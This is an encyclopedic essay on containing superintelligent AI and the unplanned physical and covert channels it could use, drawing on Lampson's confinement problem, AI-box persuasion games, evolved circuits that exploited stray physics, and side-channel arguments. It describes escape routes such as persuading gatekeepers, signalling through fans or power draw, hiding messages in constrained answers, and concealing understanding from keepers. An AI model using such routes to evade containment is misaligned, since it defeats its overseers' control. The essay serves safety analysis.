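# Unplanned channels and the containment of superintelligence

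## A system left only with routes nobody planned

In AI safety, containment means limiting what an AI system can affect or learn by restricting its connections to the world. Older texts call it boxing or confinement. Most of the discussion concerns superintelligence, a system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because people could not count on outwitting such a system once it had free access to their networks. A contained system might run on one computer in a locked room, with no network connection, and communicate with its operators only through short typed questions and answers.

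Those typed answers are a channel. A channel is any way that activity on one side of a boundary changes something an observer or instrument on the other side could detect. Planned channels are the ones designers intend and can supervise. Unplanned channels exist because real equipment has effects that its specification doesn't list. For example, a computer that works harder draws more current and warms the room.

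The thought experiment supposes that only unplanned channels remain. It has three conditions.

1. People have closed every planned channel, or supervise it well enough that the system cannot turn it to ends of its own.
2. Some device under human control has an effect that its designers did not intend to carry information or influence, and the system's activity can change that effect.
3. Something outside the boundary responds to the effect.

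The system can act on the world only if it produces an effect and something outside responds to it. Heat, for example, gives the system no influence if nothing outside registers it. The receiver is the device, service or person that registers a signal and acts on it, and much of the analysis depends on what counts as one. The premise does not specify how often real equipment meets these conditions or what the system wants. An evaluator judging the containment assumes the worst about the system's motives and asks what the equipment would permit.

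Two prisoners tapping on a shared wall illustrate the parts of such a channel. Airman Magazine's *The Code* describes how Carlyle Harris, an American pilot captured in North Vietnam in April 1965, brought a tapping code to the Hoa Lo prison in Hanoi. The code arranged the alphabet in a grid of five rows and five columns, with C also standing for K. The first group of taps gave the row and the second gave the column, so one tap followed by two meant B. The man tapping is the sender, the man in the next cell is the receiver, and the grid is the agreed code. The medium is the wall, because a wall solid enough to keep prisoners apart also carries knocks. When the neighbour heard a tap, he knocked twice to let the sender know someone was there.

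To say "God bless you", the prisoners tapped G, B and U, which took sixteen taps on that grid, and the man coming back from interrogation understood. But the code had first passed between prisoners by ordinary speech. Harris had heard of it from an instructor at survival school, and he taught it to four other prisoners while they shared a cell, a few days before the guards separated them. A contained AI system that has never dealt with its receiver has no such shared code. The receiver must either work out the code or respond without one, as a thermostat responds to warmth.

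### Lampson's borrowed program

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem long before anyone worried about containing an AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. Tax software written by a stranger would be an example. Lampson called the borrowed program a service, and saw two ways it could harm the customer even if the computer blocked all unauthorised access. It could do its job badly, which would leave the customer with wrong answers as evidence. It could also leak the data to the program's owner, usually without leaving any sign. The confinement problem is how to constrain the service so that it cannot leak. Lampson wanted a solution that would work for any program, including one written to cheat.

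Some of the leaks on his list are crude. The service can store the data until its owner next calls it, or write the data to a file that the owner can open. Others are less obvious. He sorted them all into three classes.

Storage channels use anything the supervisor (now called the operating system) stores that the service can write and an unconfined program can read. Files are the obvious example, but file locks work too. If the system stops one program from reading a file while another is writing it, the service can signal yes or no by opening or closing the file, and the other program can check whether it is open. File locks weren't designed to store information, and Lampson thought the main difficulty with storage channels was noticing every kind of storage a supervisor provides.

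Legitimate channels are those the service needs to do its work. His example is the bill, because the program's owner must receive a copy and the service can encode information in the amount. Restricting the form of bills cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder.

Lampson defined covert channels as those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as a program's effect on the system load. A program that varies how much it computes, reads and writes will slow other programs running at the same time by varying amounts, and those programs can observe the slowdowns. The channel is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that information theory supplies encodings that get a message through reliably, though more slowly, however small the effect, as long as it is not zero.

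An evaluator cannot safely ignore an effect just because it is faint. Faintness only lowers the channel's rate, and someone still has to decide what rate is tolerable.

Lampson's legitimate channels are planned channels and his covert channels are unplanned. His storage class straddles the line, since an ordinary shared file is a facility somebody meant to provide and a file lock pressed into service as a variable is not. (Later US government criteria divided covert channels into storage and timing channels, so the same word turns up with a different boundary in newer texts.)

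The simplest rule Lampson considered was total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program. He judged it "quite impractical", because even taking turns on the processor involves the supervisor. He therefore allowed calls to other programs, provided each was either confined or trusted. For the legitimate and covert channels that remained, he proposed that the customer decide in advance what goes into them, such as the amount of the bill. The supervisor would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. A customer willing to tolerate some leakage might accept a limit on its rate instead.

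All of these remedies need a list of channels to work on. Lampson held that the possible leaks through a supervisor were surprisingly numerous but certainly finite, and that every one had to be enumerated and blocked to make the supervisor trustworthy. In the same passage he conceded that there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. He listed as many as he could think of and offered the list as enough for a plausibility argument. The argument is fair, but the completeness of any real list still depends on the imagination of whoever draws it up.

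Containing a superintelligence could be easier than Lampson's problem in one way and harder in two. The owner of Lampson's service is waiting outside, knows what to look for, and can settle the code beforehand, while a contained superintelligence may have no accomplice. But it could devise a way to signal while running, whereas the service's author had to think of one before handing the program over. Lampson's customer fears disclosure, and the keepers of an AI system also have to fear that something outside will act on a signal, even if no secret ever crosses the boundary.

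### Who means to send, and which way the signal runs

Security engineers classify unplanned channels by whether the sender intends to communicate. In a *covert channel*, as defined in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), two "cooperating entities" use an unintended or unauthorised channel to pass information against the system's security policy, though neither exceeds its access rights. In a *side channel*, as NIST describes it, an attacker infers a victim's secret from a program's running time or memory use, or from incidental hardware effects such as changes in power consumption. Yan (2025), in the MIT lecture *Covert and Side Channels*, also distinguishes the two by whether the communication is intended, and notes that neither uses a medium designed for communicating. Her everyday example of a side channel is the number of pizzas people order, from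 which an outsider can infer part of what is going on.

A computer's power draw is a side channel if it accidentally reveals a secret key. It becomes a covert channel if a program on the computer speeds up and slows down to encode a message in it. A deliberate sender can choose a pattern that stands out from the noise, so an evaluator who reads that a device leaks a little by accident should be slow to treat the accidental rate as the maximum.

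The word "cooperating" in NIST's definition fits Lampson's service and its owner. It fits the contained AI less well, because the premise requires only that something outside respond, and a machine can respond without colluding with anyone. For containment, the useful test is whether the sender uses the channel deliberately, since the receiver may be an accomplice, someone who has been tricked, or a machine.

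Containment limits what a system can learn as well as what it can affect, and unplanned channels can also carry information inward. Signals passed both ways through the prisoners' wall. Harris first learned of his son's birth when another prisoner tapped the news to him, and the sender of a message learned from the two answering knocks that the channel worked. When keepers give a contained system information without meaning to, they are the senders in a side channel. The questions they choose to ask are one source of such information. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), a study of confined systems that only answer questions, rates restricting the input as one of the weaker precautions, because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any question and people have no general way to work out how much they have revealed. This argument is sound for what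 a question reveals once the system has received it, but it does not show that every physical disturbance reaching the machine is equally informative.

### How the premise came into thinking about AI

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) gave the pessimistic view its best-known early form. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could hold superhuman machines under rules or in physical confinement, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being shut in their house with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely hit on "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about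 half a minute for the masters. Vinge made a separate, economic argument against built-in rules. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

Vinge's house image is persuasive about speed, but it depends on masters who take advice. If they accepted none, they would close the only escape route he describes.

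Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) tells a story based on the same image, with humanity as the one confined to the house. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, sending one bit per second. After about six weeks people have a little over four million bits, which form something like a picture. More pictures follow every ten years, and the whole civilisation studies them in between. By the third picture, physicists have a respectable theory of the senders' universe, which has a different number of dimensions. Much later, people learn that the senders are slow, rather unintelligent beings who are running humanity's universe as a simulation and trying to teach humanity their word for "rock". Humanity hides how much it has understood, persuades the senders to grant it internet access, and then acts in their world through their own laboratories and one gullible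 helper. From the time the senders begin speaking to humanity, this takes three days by their clock and half a billion years by humanity's, a speed advantage some sixty thousand times greater than the one Vinge imagined.

Yudkowsky meant the story as a reply to people who find comfort in the fact that a finite stream of data can reveal only so much. He agreed that there is a limit, since one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But the limit is very loose. Twenty perfectly informative bits could identify one possibility out of about a million, and his characters receive four million bits before the first pause. The story proves little as evidence, because its author decides that the physicists guess right and that the keepers suspect nothing, but the arithmetic does not depend on the plot. Yudkowsky also noted that a bit conveys nothing about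 a quantity with which it has no correlation, which helps the defender. If keepers can break the correlation between what reaches the machine and what they want to hide, that protects them however clever the machine is.

Both escapes go through planned channels. Vinge's prisoner gives advice, and Yudkowsky's humanity answers when spoken to. The papers on question-answering systems, which came to be called Oracle AI, also mostly emphasize planned channels. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, examined methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but was still potentially dangerous. In his companion paper, Armstrong named persuasion as the oracle's most dangerous tool. He cited games in which Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI over text, talked three of five human gatekeepers into letting him out. Five games with one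 player are weak evidence of how often this would happen, but they show that a supervised text channel can fail without any exotic physics. Armstrong also suggested limiting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", and noted that a long enough run of answers could still carry a hidden message, as the bill could in Lampson's example.

If the keepers deal with persuasion, they still have to ask what else can get out. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, brought Lampson's answer into the discussion. His *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) defined an AI confinement problem in response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had written about a "leakproof" singularity. His later essay, *The AI containment problem*, described covert channels as ones that the designers of the confinement do not anticipate, and gave the example of an AI that signals through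 a processor's cooling fan. Yampolskiy did not expect containment to hold for long, but he hoped it would give researchers some time.

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy expected prudent developers to test an artificial general intelligence heavily before using it, and pointed out that the testing may itself be unsafe if the system has human-level intelligence or above. The container therefore has to work before anyone knows what the system inside can do. In 2017 they proposed guidelines for a container that would guard against information leakage, social engineering and cyberattacks from within.

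The sources disagree about how much of this is already achievable. Armstrong thought the physical side was largely solved. A box might be a metal cage that blocks radio waves, inside a concrete bunker, and he described the effects of such measures as "well understood". Lampson, writing about an ordinary shared computer, doubted that anyone could rigorously list the ways out. The two positions are closer than they look, because Armstrong trusted "dumb" precautions. He wrote that an oracle might conceivably hack a sophisticated lock with a blinking light, but could not kick down a wall without limbs. A wall has few effects that its builders failed to consider, though Harris's case shows that it can have some. The computer behind the wall has more, as does every device that powers, cools or monitors it.

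## Why evaluators expect routes that nobody has listed

Lampson described his list of leaks as the ones he could think of. Several writers on AI safety think an evaluator who receives a similar list for a contained superintelligence should assume it is incomplete, even when nobody can name a missing item. They argue that a real setting contains many options, that people can foresee few of them, and that a capable searcher will look for another each time people close one.

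### Domains too large to search

In this argument, a domain is a setting, such as a board game or a market, in which an agent pursues a goal. A domain is rich relative to human intelligence if its options are too many and too irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, and if people don't know enough about its workings to easily set absolute bounds on what can happen.

Tic-tac-toe, as a pure game, is not rich. Its nine squares allow fewer than 20,000 arrangements of X, O and blank, and a patient person can work out how never to lose. Chess is far too large to search exhaustively, but its rules still set some firm limits, such as that no sequence of legal moves can take a bishop from a white square to a black one.

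A chess game between two people in a room is much richer than the game the rules describe. A player who wants to win could pick a move that is likely to fool this particular opponent. He could also annoy, bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, switch pieces while nobody is looking, or pay the referee. The most elaborate option usually listed is for a machine to make badly designed circuits act as a radio and so reach a nearby wireless network. The rules of chess mention none of these options because they cover only the game, while people play it among furniture, bystanders and electrical equipment that all affect one another. The same is true of tic-tac-toe when a physical computer plays it. This is the basis for the general claim that almost all real-world domains are rich, or might be for all anyone knows.

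Because "almost all" and "might be" are vague, the claim also has a numerical version, in which people should assign at least a 1/3 probability to any superintelligence having options they cannot hold in their own minds, unless its options are as simple as those of one very restricted oracle. That oracle writes proofs, in standard set theory, of theorems that people chose beforehand. A checker reads each proof and outputs a single 0 or 1, and the keepers then destroy the checker with thermite. Even people who are very pessimistic about boxing can grant that this arrangement might work, but they object that it would be nearly useless.

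The 1/3 is a rule about how cautious to be, not a measurement, so there is no data for choosing it over 1/10. The chess list is also weaker evidence about containment than it seems, because nearly everything on it requires hands, money or conversation, all of which the premise rules out or places under supervision. Only the item about circuits remains. The number of options it leaves depends on the equipment, and a computer with fans, clocks and power supplies offers many more than a slab of concrete.

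### Options people cannot foresee

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, called an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot predict sharply what it can and cannot do. Such an agent could still be physically secure. A strong chess program is cognitively uncontainable for a novice on the board, but not in the wider world, where the novice knows it will not reach out and upset the pieces. Usually an agent is uncontainable because it is smarter than the people trying to predict it, but Yudkowsky allowed that a program less competent than they are overall could also surprise them by searching a part of the space that people handle badly.

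In the strong form, the agent knows facts that people lack, and can use them in strategies that people would not expect to work, even if shown the strategies in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house could have understood a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces. But if they had seen a sketch of an air conditioner, they would have had no reason to expect it to cool anything, because it depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody then knew. An evaluator could similarly list a route and still dismiss it as harmless, which would be worse than having an incomplete list.

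The essay *strong uncontainability* gives arguments on both sides. It argues in favour that people only partly understand some domains, such as human psychology. People in the 10th century could not have foreseen the methods of the 20th, although they belonged to the same species, and people today have no obvious right to assume that they are the first to know the true laws of the universe. The argument against is that people understand some other domains well. Chemists, for example, know enough to say that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents.

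For a sealed room, the chemist's reply is stronger than the historical analogy. Medieval builders had no tested theory of heat, whereas engineers have a very well tested theory of electricity and magnetism at the energies found in a computer room. But engineers who know the laws can still miss what their equipment can do. The air conditioner depended on a law its audience didn't know, while Lampson's file lock depended only on a mechanism that everyone involved understood but hadn't thought of using to send messages. Most unlisted routes probably also use familiar mechanisms in ways nobody has considered.

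An evaluator should trust a supposed limit less if it rests on an unproven conjecture than if it rests on tested physics. For years computer scientists used the unproven Exponential Time Hypothesis as a reason to think various problems were hard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists candidate refutations of that hypothesis among the recent output of AI systems. The paper also says that progress far beyond human level would not by itself make a system omnipotent.

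Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to prove that people cannot foresee what a superintelligence will do. He argued that anyone who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which is impossible because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. This rules out only exact and consistent prediction of specific actions, and Yampolskiy conceded that people may still predict better than chance. He also quoted the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought people could at least use the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities. The proof also doesn't apply to domains that people can work out completely, such as tic-tac-toe, which anyone who knows the basic strategy can play as well as a superintelligence could.

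Even if the proof is right, an unpredictable strategy need not be effective. A chess champion with only a king left cannot checkmate anyone, and a novice can be sure of this without knowing where the king will move next. Containment tries to put the system in the champion's position, and an evaluator who can establish a bound on the outcome does not need to predict the system's moves.

### Closing one route at a time

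When defenders discover a route, they usually block it. Suppose a system searches for actions that achieve some goal, and people forbid the best one it finds because they dislike it. The goal has not changed, so the search now returns the best action outside the ban, often a very similar one that the wording just fails to cover. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. The blog post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* illustrates it with a cleaning robot that rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and it breaks vases of other colours.

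The pattern depends on a domain with many possible actions. If somebody bans the centre square in tic-tac-toe, a few minutes' checking shows that no other square does the same job. Nobody can run that check on everything a robot might do in a shop, or every way a computer might disturb its surroundings. The pattern also requires that people have not conveyed everything they care about, since a robot that understood why its owners valued vases would need only one correction. The hope expressed in the blog post is that an AI could learn the general intention behind a series of bans. Someone judging a container cannot count on this, because they have already assumed the worst about the system's motives.

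A reader's comment under the same post describes a real case. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval war game. The rules required every fleet to keep some of its tonnage out of the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleet used warships as the tenders and swapped them with front-line ships that took damage. The rules allowed this exchange, but players had used it only in desperation. The organisers slowed the exchange down for 1982, but according to the account quoted in the comment, the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. One involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not make the whole fleet less agile.

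A war game suits this kind of search because its rules are written down and a program can calculate the effects of a change. Physical barriers can also block much more than bans do. Switching off the machine removes every route that needs it to run, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a rule against one pattern of disk activity leaves all the other patterns available. It therefore matters a great deal whether a countermeasure stops only the demonstrated route or everything that relies on the same physical effect.

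### Thompson's tone discriminator

The argument so far rests on examples that its proponents chose or made up. Better evidence comes from engineers who used automatic search to design circuits on real hardware. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) reports the best-documented case, which Thompson had presented at a conference in 1996.

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with logic cells that software can rewire. He gave the search a ten-by-ten corner of the chip, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding its output at five volts for one and at zero for the other. Thompson supplied no clock or outside timing components, either of which would have made the task easy. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones have periods around a hundred thousand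 times longer. He wrote that many people thought it could not be done.

A genetic algorithm designed the circuit. It started with 50 random configurations, loaded each into the real chip, and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. A configuration scored well if its average output voltage differed greatly between the tones. The best one passed unchanged into the next generation, and the algorithm bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with a few random mutations. No configuration in the first generation could tell the tones apart. By about generation 4,100 the output was clean, and Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000 without seeing further change. The experiment involved about 250,000 tests of five seconds each and took two to three weeks.

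Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered. A program fixed randomly chosen cells at constant values and left them fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were needed. Some of those had no connected path by which they could influence the output, but fixing them still made the circuit worse. Thompson suggested that they acted through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours. Later analysis explained most of this. The puzzling cells lie on or beside the path of certain delay-sensitive signals, and disturbing them changes the delays. The investigators could not explain how the core of the circuit worked. Everything they could observe in it was static while the input was high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse the circuit responded correctly to the pulse's length. They guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charges or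 discharges during the pulse.

A reviewer working from the circuit diagram would have dismissed those unconnected cells as irrelevant, because the diagram showed only the interactions that the chip's designers intended, and the circuit also used others. The search process was far from superintelligent, consisting of random variation and a score, with no model of electronics.

But nothing in the experiment left the chip by an unplanned route. The stray interactions joined neighbouring cells, and the answer came out through the pin Thompson had assigned to it. The circuit was also closely fitted to the conditions in which it evolved. It worked over a range of ten degrees Celsius, and it faltered when Thompson took the chip outside that range by putting a 60-watt bulb near it or opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the circuits to a different region of the chip, the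 best of them lost about 7 percent of its score, and the population needed another hundred generations to become perfect again. Effects that vary this much across a single chip would be hard to exploit at the first attempt on unfamiliar equipment.

*Evolution in Materio* describes a similar result in a different material. Researchers evolved a tone discriminator to distinguish 100 Hz from 5 kHz, although some of their attempts failed.

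### A radio nobody designed

In Thompson's experiment, the overlooked effects stayed within a few cells of each other. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) described circuits that used the room around them.

Paul Layzell built a board on which software-controlled switches could connect ten transistors in a vast number of ways. He wanted a 25 kHz oscillator (a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal) without the capacitors that normally set the timing. In preliminary trials he rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation. Random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate, which left the search with nothing to improve, so he began to reward strong output even if it was only noise. Ten of twenty runs then produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency.

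Some circuits earned high scores without oscillating stably. They had picked up and amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory, and those signals held steady for the two milliseconds that each measurement lasted. The circuit board's printed tracks served as the aerial. Nobody had asked for a radio or supplied parts intended for one. Other circuits depended on the oscilloscope Layzell was using to observe them, and stopped working when he unplugged it. Despite extensive filtering of the power supply, some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

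The radio was an inward channel. Activity in the room changed the circuit's behavior, but nothing in the room responded to the circuit except the measuring instruments. The case therefore supports the worry that keepers can let information in without meaning to, but it does not show a machine influencing a receiver outside. The oscilloscope bears more directly on containment, because it was meant only to measure the circuit and had become part of it. Bird and Layzell believed the radio was only the second device to develop a new kind of sensor in this way, after an electrochemical "ear" that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew in a dish of iron salts in 1958. So such results were rare, though few people had run experiments that could have produced them.

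Bird and Layzell also argued that a simulation could not have found the radio. A programmer has to decide beforehand which outside influences a simulated sensor can respond to, and will include only the ones that seem relevant. Their own results fit this, since their oscillator circuits failed to oscillate in simulation even with all the stray capacitance they expected the hardware to have. An evaluator who tests a simulated box will miss whatever the modeller left out. But a confined system that plans with an internal model of its surroundings has the same problem, and may have no way to correct the model.

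### Searching without an answer from outside

Both experiments scored every configuration, and the scoring had to reward partial success. Thompson's earlier attempts, which registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed, and Layzell had to give partial credit for noise. A confined system trying to affect something beyond its boundary may get no score at all. If its activity warms a thermostat in the next room, it receives no signal that this has happened, whereas Harris got a reply when his neighbour in Hanoi knocked twice.

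This is the most serious objection to using the experiments as evidence about containment. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives a general reason to take it seriously. Where tests are cheap and fast, massive trial and error can largely substitute for intelligence. In physical domains, the decisive tests are often slow, expensive and hard to access. Running many at once helps only up to a point, because knowledge has to build up in sequence. A contained system is an extreme case because its keepers control its access to tests.

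Chaos is a severe obstacle to a system that acts without feedback, but a much smaller one to a system that can watch what happens and correct its actions. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that no intelligence can predict a chaotic system far ahead, because nobody can measure the starting conditions perfectly and small errors grow. A reply, *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, accepts this limit but denies that it would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. In its example, pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each collision. After ten collisions it has grown nearly ten-million-fold, so nobody can plan a long ricochet from the first shot. But a player who can see the ball and work the flippers does not need to plan one.

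One proposal for containing an AI is to run it inside several layers of simulation and tell it nothing about the real hardware. Its computations might still alter the radio waves that leave the machine, as any computer's may, but the AI would struggle to work out how. The usual objection is that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from its own code. That is possible, but it is no better supported than the claim that the AI would struggle.

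A confined system may still have more information than Thompson's algorithm had at the start. If its training included the technical literature, it begins with what engineers have already measured, without having to rediscover it by trial. Some effects also show up inside the machine, as when one of Lampson's programs slowed another, so a system can learn about them without help from a receiver. Keepers who react to what they notice also give the system feedback, whether or not they mean to. How much a system can learn about the results of its own activity should therefore be assessed for each box and reduced. If it can learn almost nothing, the two experiments give little reason to expect a successful search, though they are still good evidence that the equipment has effects missing from its diagram.

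### From a general expectation to a particular box

People retell stories like the one about the evolved radio because they are surprising. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) chose 32 such stories from 90 submissions for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which they called a "greatest hits" collection. The stories came from researchers who had seen evolved programs exploit bugs or satisfy the letter of a request in ways nobody wanted. The collection is convincing evidence that such surprises happen in many laboratories, but it cannot show how often, because researchers don't submit anecdotes about programs that behaved as expected.

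The search for software flaws better shows how incomplete an expert list can be. Genewein and colleagues cite work in which an AI system discovered and validated nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. Each would let someone with limited rights on a machine gain greater ones. Programmers had been inspecting that code for decades, yet any list of its flaws certified as complete beforehand would have missed hundreds. The finding applies directly to a box bounded by software but only loosely to one bounded by concrete and distance, because a searcher inside can read and copy software and test each suspected flaw, but can't do the same with a wall.

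For a system to get out of a particular box by an unlisted route, an overlooked effect must exist, the system must find and control it, and something outside must respond in a way that serves the system's ends. The probability of such an escape is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each conditional on the ones before. Suppose an evaluator puts the first at 9/10 and the other two at 1/10 each. The product is 0.9 percent. If the evaluator then learns that the system gets rapid feedback and that the next room is full of networked equipment, they might raise the last two probabilities to 1/2 each, which would make the product 22.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a person can be nearly certain that unlisted effects exist and still think escape unlikely. Both experiments provide evidence mainly about the first probability. The 1/3 in the claim about rich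 domains concerns only whether people can survey the options, so it is not an estimate of any of the three.

*Strong uncontainability* raises the question of how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, of having contained an AI in a computational sandbox with no rich output. It leaves open whether the answer is closer to 20 percent or 80 percent, and general arguments probably cannot settle it. Those arguments do count heavily against claiming 99.9 percent confidence based on a list of known routes, and they justify the working assumption that any complicated box has effects its designers missed. Whether one of those effects is a usable route depends on the feedback available inside the box and the receivers outside it, so evaluators have to examine both.

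## Stating what containment must prevent

The statement "it is contained" cannot be tested because it does not specify what has to stay inside, who might notice if it got out, or how long the boundary must hold. An evaluator needs a claim that some observation could prove false, such as "for 30 days, nothing the system does will change the behaviour of any device outside the room, apart from the screen its operators read". A door lock opening at the wrong moment could prove that claim false.

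Proposals for using confined AI sometimes don't state what containment must prevent. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) would keep many superintelligences in separate boxes. It assumes that the boxes work and leaves defences against side channels out of scope, though it acknowledges that running more boxes raises the risk of at least one escape. If each of ten boxes had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 9.6 percent, so a safety claim that is good enough for one box may not be good enough for all ten.

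### Three claims, and the part a receiver plays

People who call a system contained may mean any of three things:

| Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| No information out | Something observable outside depends on what the system does |
| No information in | Something inside depends on the outside world, beyond what the keepers chose to supply |
| No effect outside | Something outside responds to the system in a way the keepers meant to rule out |

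*Guillotine* (2025), a design for isolating malicious AI models, describes an AI box as limiting what a model can "learn and do". Those limits cover the information the model receives and its effects outside the box, but a box could meet both and still leak information.

No running computer literally meets the requirement of "no information out", because it warms the room. Evaluators have to settle for a weaker requirement, usually a limit on how many bits can leak per second. The literal requirement would guarantee "no effect outside", since an observer could detect any effect, but the weaker one does not. A machine may also leak a lot of information and change nothing, if nothing nearby responds.

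Some devices pick up signals that nobody designed them to receive. *Side Channels Are Common* (Schneier on Security, 2024) reports research on ordinary PCs whose built-in microphones pick up electromagnetic leakage from the computer's own work. Audio recordings and internet calls then carry the leakage elsewhere, even after compression. The microphone alone breaks the claim about information but not the claim about effects, because somebody still has to analyse the recording.

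A network service that someone has left reachable is more dangerous, because it acts on what it receives. It also follows a published protocol, so the sender doesn't need to teach it a private code, as Harris had to teach his fellow prisoners. *The AGI Containment Problem* warns that developers may create unintended connections while working around technical problems.

People count as receivers only if they look. In the forum discussion *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever*, one participant noted that a computer with no outputs would still alter the electricity company's records through its power use. Another replied that this came to a few bits a month that "no one would extract and summarize". The electricity bill resembles the bill in Lampson's example, except that no accomplice reads it.

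*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* states as an axiom that an agent that can neither act on the world nor communicate has a negligible impact outside, even with perfect intelligence and knowledge. To support a claim of "no effect outside", an evaluator therefore needs to list receivers as well as emissions. Receivers are often easier to remove, since keepers can carry a laptop out of the next room but cannot stop a processor from giving off heat.

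### Keeping information from getting in

*Side-channels*, a 2022 post by the AI researcher who writes as davidad, accepts the common view among security engineers that side channels are inevitable for information leaving a computer, but rejects it for information entering one. An eavesdropper outside can use any physical means, such as an accurate clock or a sensitive microphone, while a program inside has only the results of its own computation. If the machine correctly computes a fixed mathematical function, it would produce the same result in any other room, so the result cannot depend on the room and the program can learn only what its inputs reveal.

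The argument needs two conditions. First, the inputs must be just as likely in a very different universe, such as one where minds made of organosilicon built the AI. Games of Go a program plays against itself qualify. A simulator of simple physics with randomly shaped objects would be more useful to engineers, at some extra risk. Second, the computer must run the program deterministically, with error-correcting memory and no clock, network or source of randomness. If a laboratory made a decent effort at this, davidad was prepared to "bet the farm" that an AI built for one task could not learn any virology through side channels. He did not think laboratories meet either condition by default.

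Commenters on the post mostly attacked the second condition. When several processors share a long sum, the rounding errors depend on how they divided it, so even a deterministic program can learn something about its hardware. Davidad answered that binary arithmetic is so natural that it reveals little, and his critics replied that each further detail of the number format reveals a few more bits. Those bits describe the computer rather than people or viruses, though they might help an attack on the sandbox. Critics also cited processor flaws that let confined code read data it should not see. Davidad thought such attacks need timing information, which his sandbox withholds, but the critics doubted anyone could find every event that might serve as a clock.

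They also disagreed about hardware faults. Davidad cited memory error rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours and estimated that training the language model GPT-3 took one to three million device-hours. Those figures give an expected 0.0002 to 0.06 faults in a whole training run, and a fault caused by a cosmic ray carries no useful information about the world. But these rates describe only spontaneous faults. *The AGI Containment Problem* noted that programs can provoke some memory faults through their pattern of memory access. When that happens, the machine no longer computes the function correctly.

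*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* turns davidad's argument into a claim of zero probability with no loss of performance. Its reasoning is that any errors left after these precautions are random, and that nobody can learn from randomness. Zero is too strong, because the critics dispute that premise.

Leaks into the box are still easier to test for than leaks out of it. Keepers can list a program's inputs, run it again with the same inputs on another machine and see whether the results match. A mismatch would show that something else got in. They have no comparable test for everything a distant instrument might pick up. For most systems, though, the first condition fails before anyone builds the box, because general-purpose AI learns from human writing.

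### Alice and the price of usefulness

An AI that knows nothing about people and cannot affect them is unlikely to help them much. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their case against boxing on this point in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that people could stop an AI from affecting anything by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, but that AI, though safe, would not cure any diseases.

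Suppose the AI may talk to one person, Alice, and people hope to get new technology through her. Alice will almost certainly have to do many things she does not fully understand, since the aim is to build what no human could build alone. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Alice then serves as the AI's arms and legs. Their point is that she may be unable to tell what the device on her bench will do, however suspicious she is, though they say readers often mistake this for a claim about manipulation. In their view, checking that a superintelligence's invention does only what it is supposed to do would be like trying to understand an alien machine whose makers had a strong incentive to deceive.

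The argument is convincing when Alice cannot check the plan, but much weaker when checking a solution is easier than inventing one, for which mathematics is the standard example. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests that a boxed AI might safely solve mathematically specified problems through interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover and is very likely to catch a false claim.

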